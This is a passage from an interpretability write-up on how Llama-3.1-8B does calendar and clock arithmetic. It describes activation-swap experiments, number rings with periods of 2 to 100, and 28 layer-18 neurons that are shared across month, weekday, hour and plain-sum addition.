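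The team also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle at layer 5 of Mistral. They concluded that the model uses the angle to identify the day of the week. This is consistent with the spokes Gupta and colleagues later described.

These experiments are strong evidence that the ring influences the model's answers, but they don't show how the model adds. Every swap replaces one named day with another, so a model that looked up its answers in a table of 49 entries would respond the same way as one that converted Thursday into a number. The team also averaged out the rest of the activation, so the swaps show that the ring is enough to identify the day, but the model may have other ways of identifying it.

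Engels and colleagues found a second ring, formed by the answers, at the end of the prompt. It appeared clearly at layer 25 of Mistral after they subtracted everything that depended only on the day or only on the number to be added. They suggested that the model may use a trigonometric method such as the Clock algorithm. But the same ring would appear if the model found the answer another way and then represented it as it represents any weekday.

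### Where Llama adds

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the two predictions in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and gave it plain sums of numbers up to 100. In the month, weekday and hour questions, the number added went up to two full cycles (24 for months). The table shows accuracy by the size of the sum, counting January and Monday as 1.

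| Task | Sum within one cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

Llama therefore does much worse when the answer wraps past December, as the addition account predicts. This alone is weak evidence, because questions with larger sums also tend to involve larger steps. And Llama 3 8B got all but one of Engels and colleagues' 144 month questions right, although 78 of them go past December. The difficulty may depend on the wording or the version of the model.

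Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to locate the calculation. This method finds a small subspace that can be copied from one prompt to another to change a single quantity. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked for the month in 93% of test cases and for the number in 98%. Just after that MLP, swapping the month mostly failed, but swapping the whole answer worked in 85% of cases. The other tasks, including plain sums, showed the same change at the same layer, even though the team had searched for each task's subspaces separately.

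If Llama rotated round the month ring, that ring should be visible here. The team found it at the named month throughout the network, but couldn't reliably find a ring of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. However, they searched only the first five principal components. Engels and colleagues found their ring of answers only after subtracting other information, so this search could have missed a fainter ring at layer 18.

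### Exchanging results between months and sums

In a more decisive test, Feucht and colleagues took Llama's result for "6 + 8 =" at layer 18 and inserted it into a question about months. If Llama uses the same addition for both tasks, it should answer "February" regardless of the question. The intervention worked about as often for months as Llama answers such questions correctly without it. The success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar and clock tasks.

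They also did the reverse, inserting the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, which made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of such insertions gave the expected sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The team suspects that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds digit in month questions, where the sums are always small.

Results of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they led to different numbers. A ring with twelve positions would put both at the same position, so this is the best evidence against rotation round the month ring. The insertions never made a month more probable as the answer to a sum, so the result at layer 18 doesn't yet seem to be a month.

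The same test helps to explain Llama's errors when the count runs past December, as in "twenty months after October". When the team inserted the results of wrongly answered questions into plain sums, Llama gave the correct total, such as 30 for 10 + 20, 63% of the time. So in many cases Llama adds correctly but fails to convert the total to a month.

### Rings based on ten

Llama still uses rings for the addition, but those rings represent numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums and found that activations repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like those in the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. When they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, they again found rings with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

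The table shows where three questions would lie on a month ring and on three of these number rings.

| Question | Sum | Period 12 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month after January | 2 | 60° | 144° | 72° | 36° |
| Six months after August | 14 | 60° | 288° | 144° | 252° |
| Three months after January | 4 | 120° | 288° | 144° | 72° |

On the month ring, 14 is at the same point as 2, because both mean February. On the rings with periods 5 and 10, 14 is at the same point as 4, which means April, and only the rings with longer periods separate 14 from 4.

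The team then steered the model by changing the positions on these rings. For instance, moving the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the answers followed the target in all four tasks. This is good evidence that the tasks share a representation, since the probes were trained without any calendar questions.

However, the team had to make the rings ten times as wide as in the original activation, which probably takes the model far from anything it encounters in ordinary text. The results also varied between prompts, as steering mostly worked for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues conclude that the rings at layer 18 may not fully override the later layers. The exchanges between tasks are better evidence because they insert results the model itself has produced.

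The results are least consistent for weekdays. The exchanges with plain sums worked only when Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They suspect that weekdays have no standard numbering in text, and they don't claim to understand the one Llama uses.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that do the adding. Using a cut-off they chose by eye, they selected 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, whose output lay largely in the subspace for the result of a plain sum. The same cut-off gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

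The table shows accuracy when the team switched off either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in that MLP. The questions on months, weekdays and hours add at most one full cycle.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 active | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

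The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to answering these questions. Accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the network must also contribute. With only the 28 active, most of the new errors in plain sums involved large numbers, which suggests that the team missed some neurons with long periods.

The neurons form separate groups, one for each period. A neuron in the period 5 group is active at every fifth sum, and its output changes the position on the ring with period 5. In Llama, each MLP neuron multiplies two quantities computed from the activation. For one of the period 5 neurons, the first quantity is high when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the number added is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The neuron therefore responds to "six hours after 15:00", where the sum is 21. The position on the ring comes from the whole group,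 whose outputs add up to an arrow that points roughly to the right place.

The two neurons with period 2 distinguish odd sums from even ones. When the team switched off only these two, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. The short periods therefore help the model tell neighbouring sums apart, which a ring with a long period would place close together.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step where the models they studied combine two angles. These neurons are a good candidate for that step in Llama.

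### What the month ring is for

The two sets of experiments fit together if the month ring is involved before and after the addition:

1. At the word "August", the ring identifies the month.
2. Attention copies the number to the last token at about layer 15, and the month by layer 18.
3. The layer 18 MLP adds 6 and 8 on the number rings.
4. Later layers turn 14 into February, and a ring of months becomes visible at the last token.

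This account predicts Engels and colleagues' results because swapping the month at the start changes one of the two numbers being added. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model at layer 28, which changes the answer after the addition is over. The model could produce both sets of results without turning the month ring by six steps.

This reconciliation covers only one model. The swaps were in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while the evidence for addition comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral could still work by rotation. It is also unclear how August becomes 8, and whether that conversion depends on the ring. Erasing the ring at "August" while leaving the rest of the activation intact would help show whether it does.

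Evidence from a different kind of question points to the same layers. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the dates of an event, such as a conference from January 13 to March 13, and had them complete a second period of the same length starting on May 13. The model has to work out the two-month gap before it can answer "July". The researchers averaged activations over all combinations of the three months to separate the parts that depend on one month, on a pair, or on all three.

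In Llama-3.1-8B, the part for each pair of months was arranged by the gap between them. Removing the part for January and March sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17, but removing the part for March and May, or for May and January, had little effect. Control experiments suggest that all three arrangements can arise because the month names occur together, as Karkada and colleagues' theory would predict.

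From layer 18, the part that depends on all three months was arranged according to the answer, and steering it changed the answer by the intended number of months. Arora and colleagues found the same sequence in seven models, although in the Gemma models the change was spread over several layers. They could use the part for the gap from questions about hours in questions about months, so this step also seems to be shared between tasks.

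This only partly matches Feucht and colleagues' account. Arora and colleagues grouped the activations by the final month, so totals of 2 and 14 fell into the same group. If those groups are tight at layer 18, the model has done some of the conversion by then, at least for this kind of question.

### Tidy shapes and compact algorithms

Llama-3.1-8B doesn't appear to add months by rotating around the month ring, although the ring's shape suggested that compact algorithm. Word co-occurrence can produce such a ring without any arithmetic, so its shape is poor evidence about how a model adds months. The number rings are better evidence because the researchers started from a place in the model where swapping activations changed the answer, and only then examined the geometry there.

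The algorithm Llama does use is compact in a different way, because largely the same 28 neurons handle months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. A separate rule for every question would require 144 rules for months, 49 for weekdays and 576 for hours, even if the number added never exceeded one cycle. Each neuron applies a fairly simple rule, such as responding to certain remainders after division by five. The calculation is general because many such rules combine, so "one algorithm" and "many rules" can both describe it.

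The conversion from 14 to February may be less general. Accuracy on months falls from 100% to 68% and then to 31%, even though subtracting 12 once or twice should work for any sum in the table. Llama also does badly on explicit questions about remainders, such as (5 + 9) mod 12. It may have learned the more common conversions separately, but Feucht and colleagues didn't investigate this step.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a summary of the work, calls the mechanism a general-purpose addition module. Llama uses it in all four of the study's tasks, but they all require counting forwards. Switching off the 28 neurons while Llama answers questions such as "what month is four months before July?" would show whether it also uses them to subtract.
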